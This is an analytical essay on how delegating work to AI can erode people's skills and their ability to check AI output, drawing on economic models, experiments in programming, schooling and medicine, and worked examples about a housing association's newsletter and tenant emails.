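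The two cases differ in whether delegated work itself loses value as delegation grows. With no delegation the average is *S*(0), and with full delegation it is *D*(1). The team gains from full delegation if *D*(1) is higher than *S*(0), as it is for the notices (12 against 10) but not for the repair articles (7 against 10). The lost skill, *S*(1), does not affect this comparison. How badly the team would now write its own notices matters only if it might have to write them again.

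This supports people who see delegation as specialization, because evidence of deskilling doesn't show that anyone is worse off. But it also makes a good first year weak evidence for their view. The quizzes are evidence that deskilling isn't the only danger, because the team lost the whole benefit there without losing any skill.

Counting later losses can even mislead a team that decides one step at a time. For both the notices and the articles, a team that counts more than a third of the internality will not start delegating, because the first step lowers the long-run average. It avoids the bad articles but also misses the better notices. Herrnstein and colleagues' formula assumes that the best choice is a mixture, which isn't true for the notices. To find the best outcome there, someone has to compare doing all the notices by hand with delegating them all, and people who delegate step by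 step never do this.

In principle the team could rate the AI's articles separately and watch whether *D* falls. At a share of one tenth, *D* would already be 11.5 for the repair articles, against 12 for the notices. In practice a newer AI model might hide the effect of vaguer briefs by raising the ratings in the same months. The decline could also begin outside the team. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an AI that learns from what workers do. Workers who delegate give it little new to learn from, so each of them slightly lowers the quality of AI for everyone else. This effect is an externality, so even a worker who looked after her own future perfectly would ignore it.

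For beginners, *S*(0) includes skill that they don't have yet. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who relies more on AI whenever its work is better than their own, which is very close to melioration. Although the AI in the model never gets worse, heavy reliance can leave the learner worse off than having no AI, because the learner would have overtaken it with enough practice. Huang and Vishnoi stress that this happens without any conflict of interest, since the learner is only following observed performance. If an AI is better than an expert who can't improve any further, handing work over to it would suit the expert, but a trainee could lose from the same handover.

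### Caosun and Aral's model

The two curves describe where people end up, but someone may reasonably accept a lower income in ten years for a higher one now. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, put this trade-off into a model of a worker and an AI tool. If the AI's share of the work is *x*, the worker's output is

output = (1 − *x*) × skill + *x* × (*α* + *β* × skill − *γx*)

The (1 − *x*) part is what she produces unaided, and the rest is what she produces with AI. The number *α* measures how much the tool adds whoever uses it, while *β* measures how much its usefulness depends on her skill. A standard letter needs little from the person who requests it (high *α*, low *β*), but a list of possible diagnoses is worth more to an experienced doctor (high *β*). The *γ* term makes each further bit of AI use less productive than the last. Skill follows a second equation:

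yearly change in skill = *κ* × [(1 − *x*) × maximum skill − skill]

Someone who never uses AI approaches her maximum skill, and someone who gives AI half the work drifts towards half that maximum. The parameter *κ* sets how fast people learn and forget. The discount rate *δ* sets how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it is in the future.

The best policy for the person deciding leads to one of five regions, depending on *α* and *β*. Caosun and Aral offer the examples as illustrations and did not measure any of these jobs.

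| Region | AI use | Long-run result compared with no AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Part of the work | Worse | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting |
| III | All of the work | Worse | Customer service scripts |
| IV | Part of the work | Better | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | All of the work | Better | Data entry, standard letters |

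The notices belong in Region V, and the repair articles end up much like Region III. Caosun and Aral say that a job's region depends on both the tool and how people build it into the work. They also find that AI raises output at first in every region where people adopt it, so a firm that looks only at output cannot tell Region II from Region IV.

The borders are easy to work out when *β* = 1. Caosun and Aral set *κ* at 0.3, *δ* at 0.1 and maximum skill at 1. Each additional percent of her work that a worker keeps delegating to AI eventually lowers her skill by one percent of its maximum. Because the skill fades gradually and later losses count for less, this loss has only *κ*/(*κ* + *δ*) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 of the weight it would have if it all came immediately. A worker who plans ahead therefore adopts AI once *α* is above 0.75, but her long-run output is higher than without AI only once *α*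 is above 1.25 (if *γ* is more than 0.25; otherwise she switches to full automation before *α* reaches 1.25).

Between 0.75 and 1.25, she adopts AI knowing that she will end up producing less than before. When *α* = 1 and *γ* = 1, for example, she gives AI an eighth of her work and her output jumps by 11%. It stays above its old level for almost seven years and eventually settles 1.6% below it. Discounted at 10% a year, all her future output is worth 10.16 with AI and 10 without it, so she gains by her own standards.

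Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. They reserve the term "augmentation trap" for the worse case in which a worker's lifetime welfare, judged with her own discount rate, is lower than it would have been if AI had never been introduced. The worker with the eighth of her tasks delegated has followed a primrose path, since her output ends below where it started. But she is not in the augmentation trap, because seven better years more than make up for the small permanent loss.

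### When a manager decides

The trap appears when the person who sets AI use doesn't bear the consequences of the lost skill. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay about three years (*δ* = 0.33) with a worker who plans a ten-year career (*δ* = 0.1). With *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 1.3, the worker would settle at an AI usage of 0.14, while the manager would set it at 0.26. At the manager's level, the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. The manager gets the extra output in those three years, and much of the skill loss comes after the manager has left.

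This example shows overuse but not yet a trap. Caosun and Aral don't state *γ* for it, but *γ* = 1 reproduces their usage figures. With that value, their equations give the worker a lifetime total of 10.07 under the manager's policy, compared with 10 without AI and 10.25 if she had chosen for herself. A manager with a two-year horizon would push her total below 10. The same equations also cover a worker who chooses for herself but ignores some or all of the value of keeping her skill.

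| Who sets AI use | Long-run usage | Worker's lifetime total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0 | 10.00 |
| Worker, counting the whole skill cost | 0.14 | 10.25 |
| Manager with a three-year horizon | 0.26 | 10.07 |
| Manager with a two-year horizon | 0.30 | 9.91 |
| Worker, counting half the skill cost | 0.31 | 9.87 |
| Worker, ignoring the skill cost | 0.48 | 8.74 |

Even a patient manager can cause a trap if the worker values her skill for reasons that the firm ignores. She may use it in side projects or to get a job elsewhere. Caosun and Aral expect a software engineer to resist a workflow that erodes her coding if she works in a city full of employers, and to have less reason to resist it if she works in a company town. With the numbers above and a firm as patient as the worker, her lifetime gain disappears if her skill is worth almost a quarter as much to her outside the job as inside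 it.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same idea to whole organisations. The manager saves on wages, but the organisation later becomes less able to adapt. In the paper's simulations, the savings are worth more than ten times the measurable later cost at the manager's discount rate, unless the firm keeps an apprenticeship scheme. According to the paper, managers who read these figures correctly still choose the trap because no account records the lost ability to adapt.

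### Does choosing for oneself protect people?

Caosun and Aral prove that a worker who chooses her own AI usage never falls into the trap. Their proof is that she could have chosen not to use AI at all, so if she picks the usage with the best lifetime total, that total can't be lower than it would be without AI.

If this applied to real people, it would largely answer the worry about stepwise delegation for anyone who isn't following orders. Nobody made the newsletter team use AI. But the proof assumes that the chooser really does pick the best lifetime total, and that means counting the skill cost in full. In Caosun and Aral's model her best usage at any moment is

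*x* = [*α* + (*β* − 1) × skill − *κ* × maximum skill × (value of a little more skill)] / 2*γ*

The last term inside the brackets is the loss from declining skill. A meliorating worker ignores it, just as the meliorating newsletter team ignores the internality. As the bottom row of the table shows, her output jumps by 30% at first, falls below its old level after a little over two years, and ends 25% lower. She falls into the trap even though no manager is involved. Counting half the loss isn't enough to keep her out of it, although it kept most of the gain for the team with the quizzes.

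So the result shows that free choice protects people who see everything they stand to lose and act on it, but it gives no reason to think that people do this. Caosun and Aral note that workers can be the impatient party, for instance when a promotion depends on this quarter's output. They also say that raising awareness of skill loss will not prevent it, because in their model a fully informed person still adopts AI. That is true of someone who judges the early gains to be worth the loss, and she has nothing to regret. But a meliorator who has not noticed the loss could choose very differently once told about it.

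A person may see what she loses by delegating to AI and still delegate. Like Caosun and Aral, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) observe in *Taking the Easy Way Out* that having AI available cannot make life worse for someone with no self-control problem, because she can choose not to use it. They then suppose that this choice takes effort. In their model, a junior researcher chooses between a short project with an immediate payoff of 1 and a long project with a larger, later payoff. The effort of passing up an immediate payoff lowers her utility by an amount that grows with the square of what she gives up.

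Suppose someone's projects succeed half the time without AI and 80% of the time with it. Success is worth 1 immediately on the short project and 2, after discounting, on the long one. Resisting temptation reduces a project's value by the square of the immediate payoff given up. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5² = 0.75, which beats the short project at 0.5. With AI available, she could have an expected 0.8 immediately. If she is patient enough to refuse the AI so that she can learn, the long project is worth only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The short project without AI is worth 0.5 − 0.3² = 0.41, so she switches to it. Although she never uses the AI, its availability reduces the value of her best choice from 0.75 to 0.41 and changes what she works on.

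Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the switch depends on the squared cost and would not happen if the cost were linear. The loss of welfare would remain. Their model also allows the opposite effect, in which the temptation of AI makes it so unpleasant to stay unskilled that the researcher learns more than she otherwise would. Even then she is worse off by her own standards, so skill alone doesn't show whether she has gained or lost.

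### Models, not measurements

The models show that a certain kind of bad outcome is possible and what it would depend on, but they can't show how common it is. None of their results measures what AI does to people. The newsletter example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and Caosun and Aral chose their numbers as illustrations. They say that nobody can observe *α* or *β* directly and that no practical test yet shows whether a particular workplace has fallen into the trap.

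Different assumptions lead to similar results, which mildly supports the general idea. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, assume that people work only as hard as seems worthwhile today, and that hard work builds skill. Better AI then never lowers output at a given level of skill, but it can leave fewer people skilled. Suppose half the workers are skilled and produce 14 each, while the rest produce 10, for an average of 12. Better AI raises skilled output to 15, and the others still produce 10 with less effort. If the lost practice reduces the skilled group to a quarter of all workers, the average falls to 11.25.

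Aouad and colleagues find that this requires skills that fade quickly, such as knowledge of a new programming library. They also report that output can fall even when workers look ahead. That finding is compatible with Caosun and Aral's proof, because someone who works less hard may be content to produce less.

But all these models assume that heavy reliance on AI gets in the way of learning, so their agreement is not evidence that it does. Caosun and Aral go further and assume that any use of AI reduces skill on balance, which rules out a good AI tutor. The trap may not depend on this stronger assumption, since Cai's model still produces one when moderate use speeds up learning, provided that full delegation slows it down.

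Caosun and Aral's model also contains only one skill, so it cannot represent a worker who loses one skill while gaining another. For example, a programmer who hands over routine coding may lose fluency in a programming language but get better at designing systems or evaluating the AI's work. People who see delegation as specialization expect this exchange, and Caosun and Aral accept that such a worker could be better off even in Region II.

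## Does using AI now make people worse at later work, and do they notice?

Researchers have begun to test whether relying heavily on AI harms the skills of programmers, school pupils, lawyers and doctors.

Someone who says that AI is making people worse may mean any of three things. In the newsletter team's case, it could mean that the members' own writing has declined, that the decline harms them, or that they ignored this harm when they decided how much to delegate. The worry about a negative internality is justified only if all three are true. An accountant who has forgotten long division has lost a skill without being harmed, and someone who drives to work knowing it will make them less fit has considered the harm and accepted it.

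There is fairly good evidence that beginners learn less when AI does their practice for them. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, and almost nobody has measured whether people take such losses into account.

### Learners who let AI do the practice

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Straight afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

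The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all 26 of its members finished and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

The average hides large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways.

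| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
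| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The two people at the top of the table let AI write their code, as did the four who had it write everything, but these two then asked questions about the code. This suggests that people can delegate a task and still learn it. The groups are tiny, though, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been keener or quicker learners.

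The experiment also lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later. Everyone received a flat fee and was told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to care about learning. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, but the result doesn't favor the company's commercial interests.

A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), summarised in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), gives better evidence that the kind of help matters. Giving high-school students an ordinary ChatGPT interface for mathematics raised their grades on practice problems by 48% but lowered their grades on exams without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints also raised practice grades, and its users did not do worse on the exam. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, notes that both versions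 used the same underlying model and that teachers had helped to shape the tutor's guidance. The researchers decided which students got which version, so the difference is unlikely to come from keener students picking the better tool.

Until the exam, a student using the ordinary chatbot had good reason to be pleased with their practice grades. Those grades were misleading in the same way as the early rise in output in Caosun and Aral's model.

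In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This last result is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because people chose whether to ask, and those who find the puzzles hard may ask more.

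Yao looked for the same effect over years instead of minutes, using records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a programming website that also runs contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After the release of ChatGPT, users with stronger signs of AI use improved slightly less. Those whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

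But Yao found this link only among ordinary users, with no significant link among people who had qualified for two international contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants who reached the university-level contest, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

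Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to help them practise while others have it do the practice for them, and that the qualifying rounds filter out the second group. This fits the school experiment. However, someone who solves problems at the first attempt may just be a good programmer, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern, if any, is due to AI.

Some researchers have found no effect. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large American university that compared courses more and less exposed to AI. The arrival of ChatGPT had no significant effect on grades, and students reported understanding their courses as well as before. Grades are an imperfect test, because AI can improve the coursework that counts towards them. Kewenig and colleagues also warn that journals may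 be more likely to publish striking results than null ones, so it is too early to draw an overall conclusion.

There is also no good way yet to look for the effect across a whole economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies have records of enormous numbers of conversations, but these don't show what users can do alone. Experiments can test this, but only on a few hundred people at a time.

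### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Relying on AI may keep learners from building a skill. It may also cause experts to lose skills they already have, though this presumably takes longer. Most of the evidence for this loss comes from one branch of medicine.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a small camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. Because the system was on for some days and off for others, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived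 with those done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, a few months of part-time use was enough to cut their detection rate by about a fifth.

There are good reasons to doubt that using AI caused the fall in adenoma detection. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,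 thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, so they may have been as good at spotting adenomas as before but more rushed.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that two related measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and this fall may have missed statistical significance only because the study was too small. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall at all.

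After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% in examinations that used it, higher than in those that didn't, which would suggest that AI helped. But the same doctors' rate without AI had been 28.4% a few months earlier. The newsletter's repair articles showed the same pattern. However, an influx of patients with fewer adenomas could also explain the doctors' results, because it would lower detection rates both with and without AI, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not significant after adjustment.

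A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found the opposite. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the researchers followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 examinations of similar patients. Examinations without AI did not get worse. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved even when the AI was off, and the others stayed about the same. This study also had weaknesses, since it covered a single centre and some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, mentions a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

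The Polish result justifies running a proper experiment, but it isn't yet good evidence that AI generally makes doctors worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling in clinical reasoning and found only the Polish study.

Interviews suggest how such a loss could happen. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff at a group of North American hospitals that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better. But one specialist who used to sense immediately when a complicated plan was wrong found that he now did so less often. "My intuition is rusting," he said. Another staff member used to work out three or four plans by hand for each patient, but now often stopped after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough.

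By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans, said they had become slower at planning by hand. When Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, it took them longer than it used to. The researchers call this an informal exercise, and it cannot establish much with so few people and no comparison group. The staff's accounts are still useful because they describe a change that the hospitals' own figures on speed and quality did not show.

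### When a lost skill costs something

It doesn't matter that the dosimetrists have become slower at planning by hand if they never have to do it again and nothing else depends on it. Yao accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable.

The most obvious exception is when the AI is unavailable. Students may have to take exams without it, programmers may have to do contests and job interviews without it, and anyone can lose access in an outage. One dosimetrist told Ehsan and colleagues that if the system went down for a week, the staff would be in trouble before they remembered how to manage without it.

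How often the AI is absent can decide whether using it was worthwhile. Suppose that using AI adds *g* to the quality of work when it is on, and that lost practice takes away *l* when it is off. People come out ahead if the share of work they do with AI is more than

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's rate rises by 8.1 points with AI and falls by 6 without it, the clinic detects more overall as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors who worked without it may already have lost some skill through using it on other days. If that lost skill accounts for 6 of the 8.1 points, AI's true gain is only 2.1 points, and the clinic needs to use it in more than 74% of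 examinations. These figures come from different sources and may not be comparable, but they illustrate why occasional use could be the worst arrangement for some skills. If a clinic always uses AI, the lost skill affects its results only when the system fails.

Even this calculation treats every adenoma as equally important. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas doctors find with AI are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancer or deaths. Likewise, if the Polish doctors mostly missed small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, their patients may have been little worse off.

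Losing a skill also matters if the AI is wrong and only someone with the skill would notice. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did worst at finding errors, the ability they would most need to check an AI's code.

Some skills matter because other work depends on them, as the newsletter team's briefs depended on what it learned by writing repair articles. Delegating the work that builds these skills is riskier for beginners than for experts, because beginners need simple skills to learn harder ones. A student who never learns to read code may be unable to become a senior programmer, while a senior programmer who forgets how to use a library loses only that skill.

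Finally, people may value a skill for its own sake or for what it gets them elsewhere. Some of the cancer specialists feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice", which would be a loss to them even if every patient received a perfect plan. Caosun and Aral's software engineer has a more practical concern, because she needs her coding skills to get another job. But losing 18 rating points probably doesn't matter to a Codeforces user who only ever wanted to build websites with AI.

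The experiments showed that people scored lower on a test. How much the lower scores matter depends on what those people did afterward, which the researchers didn't track.

### Do people count the cost?

People can misjudge how much AI helps them even without any loss of skill. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Software developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI, yet believed it made them 20–24% faster. AI coding tools have improved enormously since early 2025, so the slowdown may well have gone. But the developers were experienced and doing familiar work, and they still misjudged their own speed by around 40 percentage points.

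A preregistered experiment with 1,237 people found a milder form of the same illusion in simple mental tasks. People expected to finish faster with AI but took about as long as they did alone. They did not make this mistake when they imagined getting help from another person. They also said the tasks took less effort with AI, which may explain the illusion, since time can seem to pass faster when work is easier.

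The METR developers' mistake differs from melioration because they were wrong about the immediate payoff. Someone who makes both mistakes will delegate even more than the meliorating newsletter team, because they will also hand over work they could do faster themselves. But if people use AI to make their work easier, they are getting what they want, and are wrong only in thinking that it also makes them faster.

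Evidence on whether people notice their own loss of skill is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with AI reported learning less than programmers without it did, and they had in fact learned less. But they reported this after taking a quiz that may have shown them how much they had missed, and most people never take such a quiz at work.

The cancer specialists did notice that they were losing skills, but it took them months. Staff who tended to reflect on their work noticed first. In one workshop, participants described near misses that they had never before connected with losing their skills. Ehsan and colleagues think the newest staff are the most at risk, and they may also be the least able to notice. Unlike a dosimetrist with ten years' experience, a trainee has no memory of working faster to compare with.

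People who track their own results can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Heydari gives the example of a worker whose score with AI falls from 90 to 85 while her score without it falls from 80 to 70. AI's advantage has grown from 10 points to 15, so she has more reason to be impressed by it even though she does worse both with and without it. Heydari adds that testing someone without AI shows what they can do now, but not what they would have learned if they hadn't used it.

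Most of the cancer specialists did not change what they did after noticing the loss, but a few found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues tried to predict the AI's plan, and whoever came closest won a free coffee.

They may not have had much choice, so we can't conclude that they were ignoring the loss of skill. When one of them called for time to practise by hand, a hospital administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." This looks more like Caosun and Aral's impatient manager than like melioration. Others may have knowingly accepted some loss of skill because they thought faster treatment for their patients was worth it.

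Researchers could test this directly by showing some randomly chosen workers how well they now do without AI, then checking whether they delegate less than colleagues who weren't shown. If they do, they had probably been overlooking the loss. If they don't, they may have already known about it, or not minded. None of these studies did this, so there is no estimate of *μ* for real delegation. The claim that people ignore the loss rests mostly on laboratory games with two keys, and on the fact that people are often wrong about much simpler effects of AI.

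### Benefits that people may also overlook

Using AI can also improve a person's later work. A meliorator would ignore this positive internality, just as they would a negative one, and so might use AI too little or choose the wrong kind.

The clearest example is an experiment described by Kewenig and colleagues, in which people practised writing cover letters while an AI tool showed them good examples. They put in less effort than others during practice, but later, without help, they wrote better letters than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors. This contradicts the assumption in Caosun and Aral's model that any use of AI reduces skill on balance. It also shows that less effort does not always mean less learning, perhaps because a good example teaches some things faster than trial and error.

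Yao describes a call centre where workers had been using an AI assistant. When it broke down, they still handled customers' chats faster than they had before they got it. Some of this may be due to their extra months on the job, but they had clearly not become helpless. In Yao's other example, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, but the player still has to find every move and so gets more practice.

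It is less clear who benefits. In a three-month experiment, also described by Yao, patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers then did better than colleagues who had not had AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly, so AI may have taught some of them and merely done the work for others. The greater benefit to senior lawyers agrees with Okumura and colleagues' finding that strong doctors gained the most, but not with the chess result. Beginners can gain as well. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

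If people choose AI tools by how helpful they feel, they could easily pass over one that would make them better at their jobs. Kewenig and colleagues asked 297 office workers to write two short documents with AI. For the first, some of them used an interface that made them spell out their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group produced better documents than the others on both tasks, even though everyone used the ordinary interface for the second. Yet they rated the AI as less helpful and more demanding. The second task came in the same session and people still had AI, so this is not evidence of a lasting skill.

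Delegation might also help people outside the delegated task, if they put the time they save into more valuable skills. Researchers know little about whether this happens. Kewenig and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which office workers saved time with AI but did not detectably change which tasks they did. In a two-year study they also cite, programmers who used AI to complete lines of code put more of their effort into writing code and less into managing projects, and they worked alone more often. This shift might improve their programming or make them worse at working with others.

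In the hospitals that Ehsan and colleagues studied, faster planning let staff treat more patients, which may matter more to the patients than anything the staff lost. But this benefit is different from staff replacing one skill with a better one, which would leave them better off too. To find out whether people make that trade, researchers would have to test delegators on both the work they took up and the work they gave up.

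## What is lost when people can no longer judge the delegate?

Some of the hospital staff in Ehsan and colleagues' study became slower at planning by hand, which may never matter if the AI keeps working. The specialist's fading sense for a bad plan is more serious, because it could harm a patient even when the AI is running normally.

The newsletter team might forget how to write and still judge writing well, just as most restaurant critics judge food without being able to run a kitchen. Whether the team can still judge well depends on what judging involves.

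### The steps of judging

To judge a delegate, people have to say what they want, look at some of its work, recognise errors, compare the delegate with an alternative, and correct or dismiss the delegate if necessary. For the repair articles, some of these steps require knowledge that the team used to get from writing, and others require only time or authority.

| Step | What it takes with a repair article | Does it need the lost skill? |
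|---|---|---|
| Say what is wanted | Knowing which flats are damp and what tenants have already tried | Yes, for anything beyond a vague request |
| Look at some of the work | A free hour | Hardly |
| Recognise an error | Knowing that blocking an air vent makes damp worse | Usually |
| Compare with an alternative | A second draft, and a way to tell which is better | Not to get the draft, but often to compare the two |
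| Correct or dismiss | Authority, and someone else who can do the work | To correct, yes; to dismiss, no |

Looking at the work takes little skill but a lot of time, and Anthropic's non-technical staff already don't have time to read everything their agents produce. Dismissing a delegate takes only authority and an alternative. The newsletter team still has the authority, but it has no good alternative if nobody on the team can write about damp any more and rival AI systems make the same mistakes.

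A weak step limits what the other steps can achieve. Suppose the team reads half the articles, recognises 40% of the errors in those, and corrects every error it recognises. It then corrects 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all errors. Reading every article would double that to 40%, but the team would have to know more about repairs to go higher.

### What missed errors cost

Suppose the housing association lets AI answer 1,000 emails from tenants and saves half an hour on each. The AI makes an error in 5% of its replies, and an error that nobody catches takes 20 hours to sort out. If we ignore the time spent on checking, the association gains

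hours gained = 1,000 × [0.5 − error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) × 20]

The AI makes 50 errors. If staff catch 80% of them, the 10 they miss take up 200 hours, and the association gains 300 hours overall. If staff catch only 20%, the 40 they miss take up 800 hours, and the association loses 300 hours overall. The difference is due entirely to the staff's judgement, since the AI and the emails are the same in both cases.

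| Error rate | Staff catch 80% | Staff catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +300 hours | −300 hours |
| 1% | +460 hours | +340 hours |

With the better AI, good judgement is worth 120 hours instead of 600. Once the error rate drops below 2.5%, delegation saves time overall even if nobody catches any of the errors. This is a good argument for seeing delegation as specialization, since AI has been getting more reliable and may need less and less checking.

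The association could easily respond to a better AI in ways that bring the loss back. At a 5% error rate, it is worth spending up to 36 minutes per email to catch 80% of errors instead of 20%, but at 1%, only about seven minutes. Sensible managers will therefore cut back on checking, and staff will get less practice at spotting errors. This does no harm while the error rate stays low, but if a software update or an unfamiliar kind of email pushes it back to 5%, the association loses 300 hours.

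It might not find out quickly, either. In 1,000 replies, staff who catch 80% of a good AI's 10 errors see eight, while staff who catch 20% of a bad AI's 50 errors see ten. The two offices would report almost the same number of mistakes, although one gains 460 hours and the other loses 300.

People also tend to give a reliable worker more important jobs. The association might start using the better AI for letters about evictions, where a missed error could lose the association 100 hours. With staff who catch 20% of errors, it would again lose 300 hours.

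### When quality shows

Phillip Nelson observed in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) that buyers can judge some qualities of a product by inspecting it and others only by using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added qualities that ordinary use never reveals. Economists now call products search, experience or credence goods, depending on which of these three kinds of quality matters most.

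One loaf of bread can have all three kinds of quality. A customer sees in the shop whether it is burnt, finds out at breakfast whether it tastes good, and never learns whether the flour contained traces of pesticide. Taste matters most to most customers, so bread is mainly an experience good.

Patients can't always tell whether medical advice was good, even after following it. A patient knows within an hour whether a painkiller works, but Darby and Karni pointed out that someone who has had an appendix removed feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. To judge the surgeon's advice, the patient would need to know what would have happened without the operation.

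AI work can be any of these. The newsletter team can see at once whether an illustration is ugly. A program with a serious bug may crash the first time someone runs it. But if an AI system wrongly tells a tenant that she has no right to compensation, she will probably not claim any, and nobody will correct the mistake.

Whether an error is noticed before use, afterwards or never also depends on who is looking at the work. A plumber would see that an article about radiators is wrong before it was printed, while the newsletter team would find out when tenants complained of the cold. A tenant who followed bad advice about damp might blame a wet winter and never learn that the advice was wrong. As people lose knowledge of a subject, errors they used to catch before use start to show up afterwards or not at all.

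Good writing used to help readers a little in judging a delegate, because a person who wrote clearly about tenancy law had often put some effort into the subject. AI systems write clearly about everything, so readers can no longer infer much from clear writing.

### Judging the worker instead of the work

People who cannot judge a piece of work can try to judge whoever did it. Hardwig, the philosopher who defended believing one's doctor, described this kind of trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks it need not be. He imagines a novice listening to two experts who disagree. The novice cannot follow the reasons behind either opinion, but may still have grounds to think one expert's reasons are better. Goldman suggests looking at how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right.

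These clues work less well for AI than for people. Goldman notes that only insiders can check many of the claims in an expert's argument. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, which Goldman considers a reasonable but inconclusive sign of knowledge. He is more doubtful about quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too. A chatbot answers almost every objection quickly and smoothly, whether or not it is right.

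Agreement can also mislead when the sources that agree are not independent. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to his credibility, however many there are. AI systems do not depend on one another that completely, but they are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

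The test scores that AI companies publish are roughly equivalent to credentials, but a high average score is little evidence that one particular boiler date is right. The companies' financial interests are easy to see, but knowing them doesn't help much either, because a company profits from selling its assistant whether or not a given answer is right.

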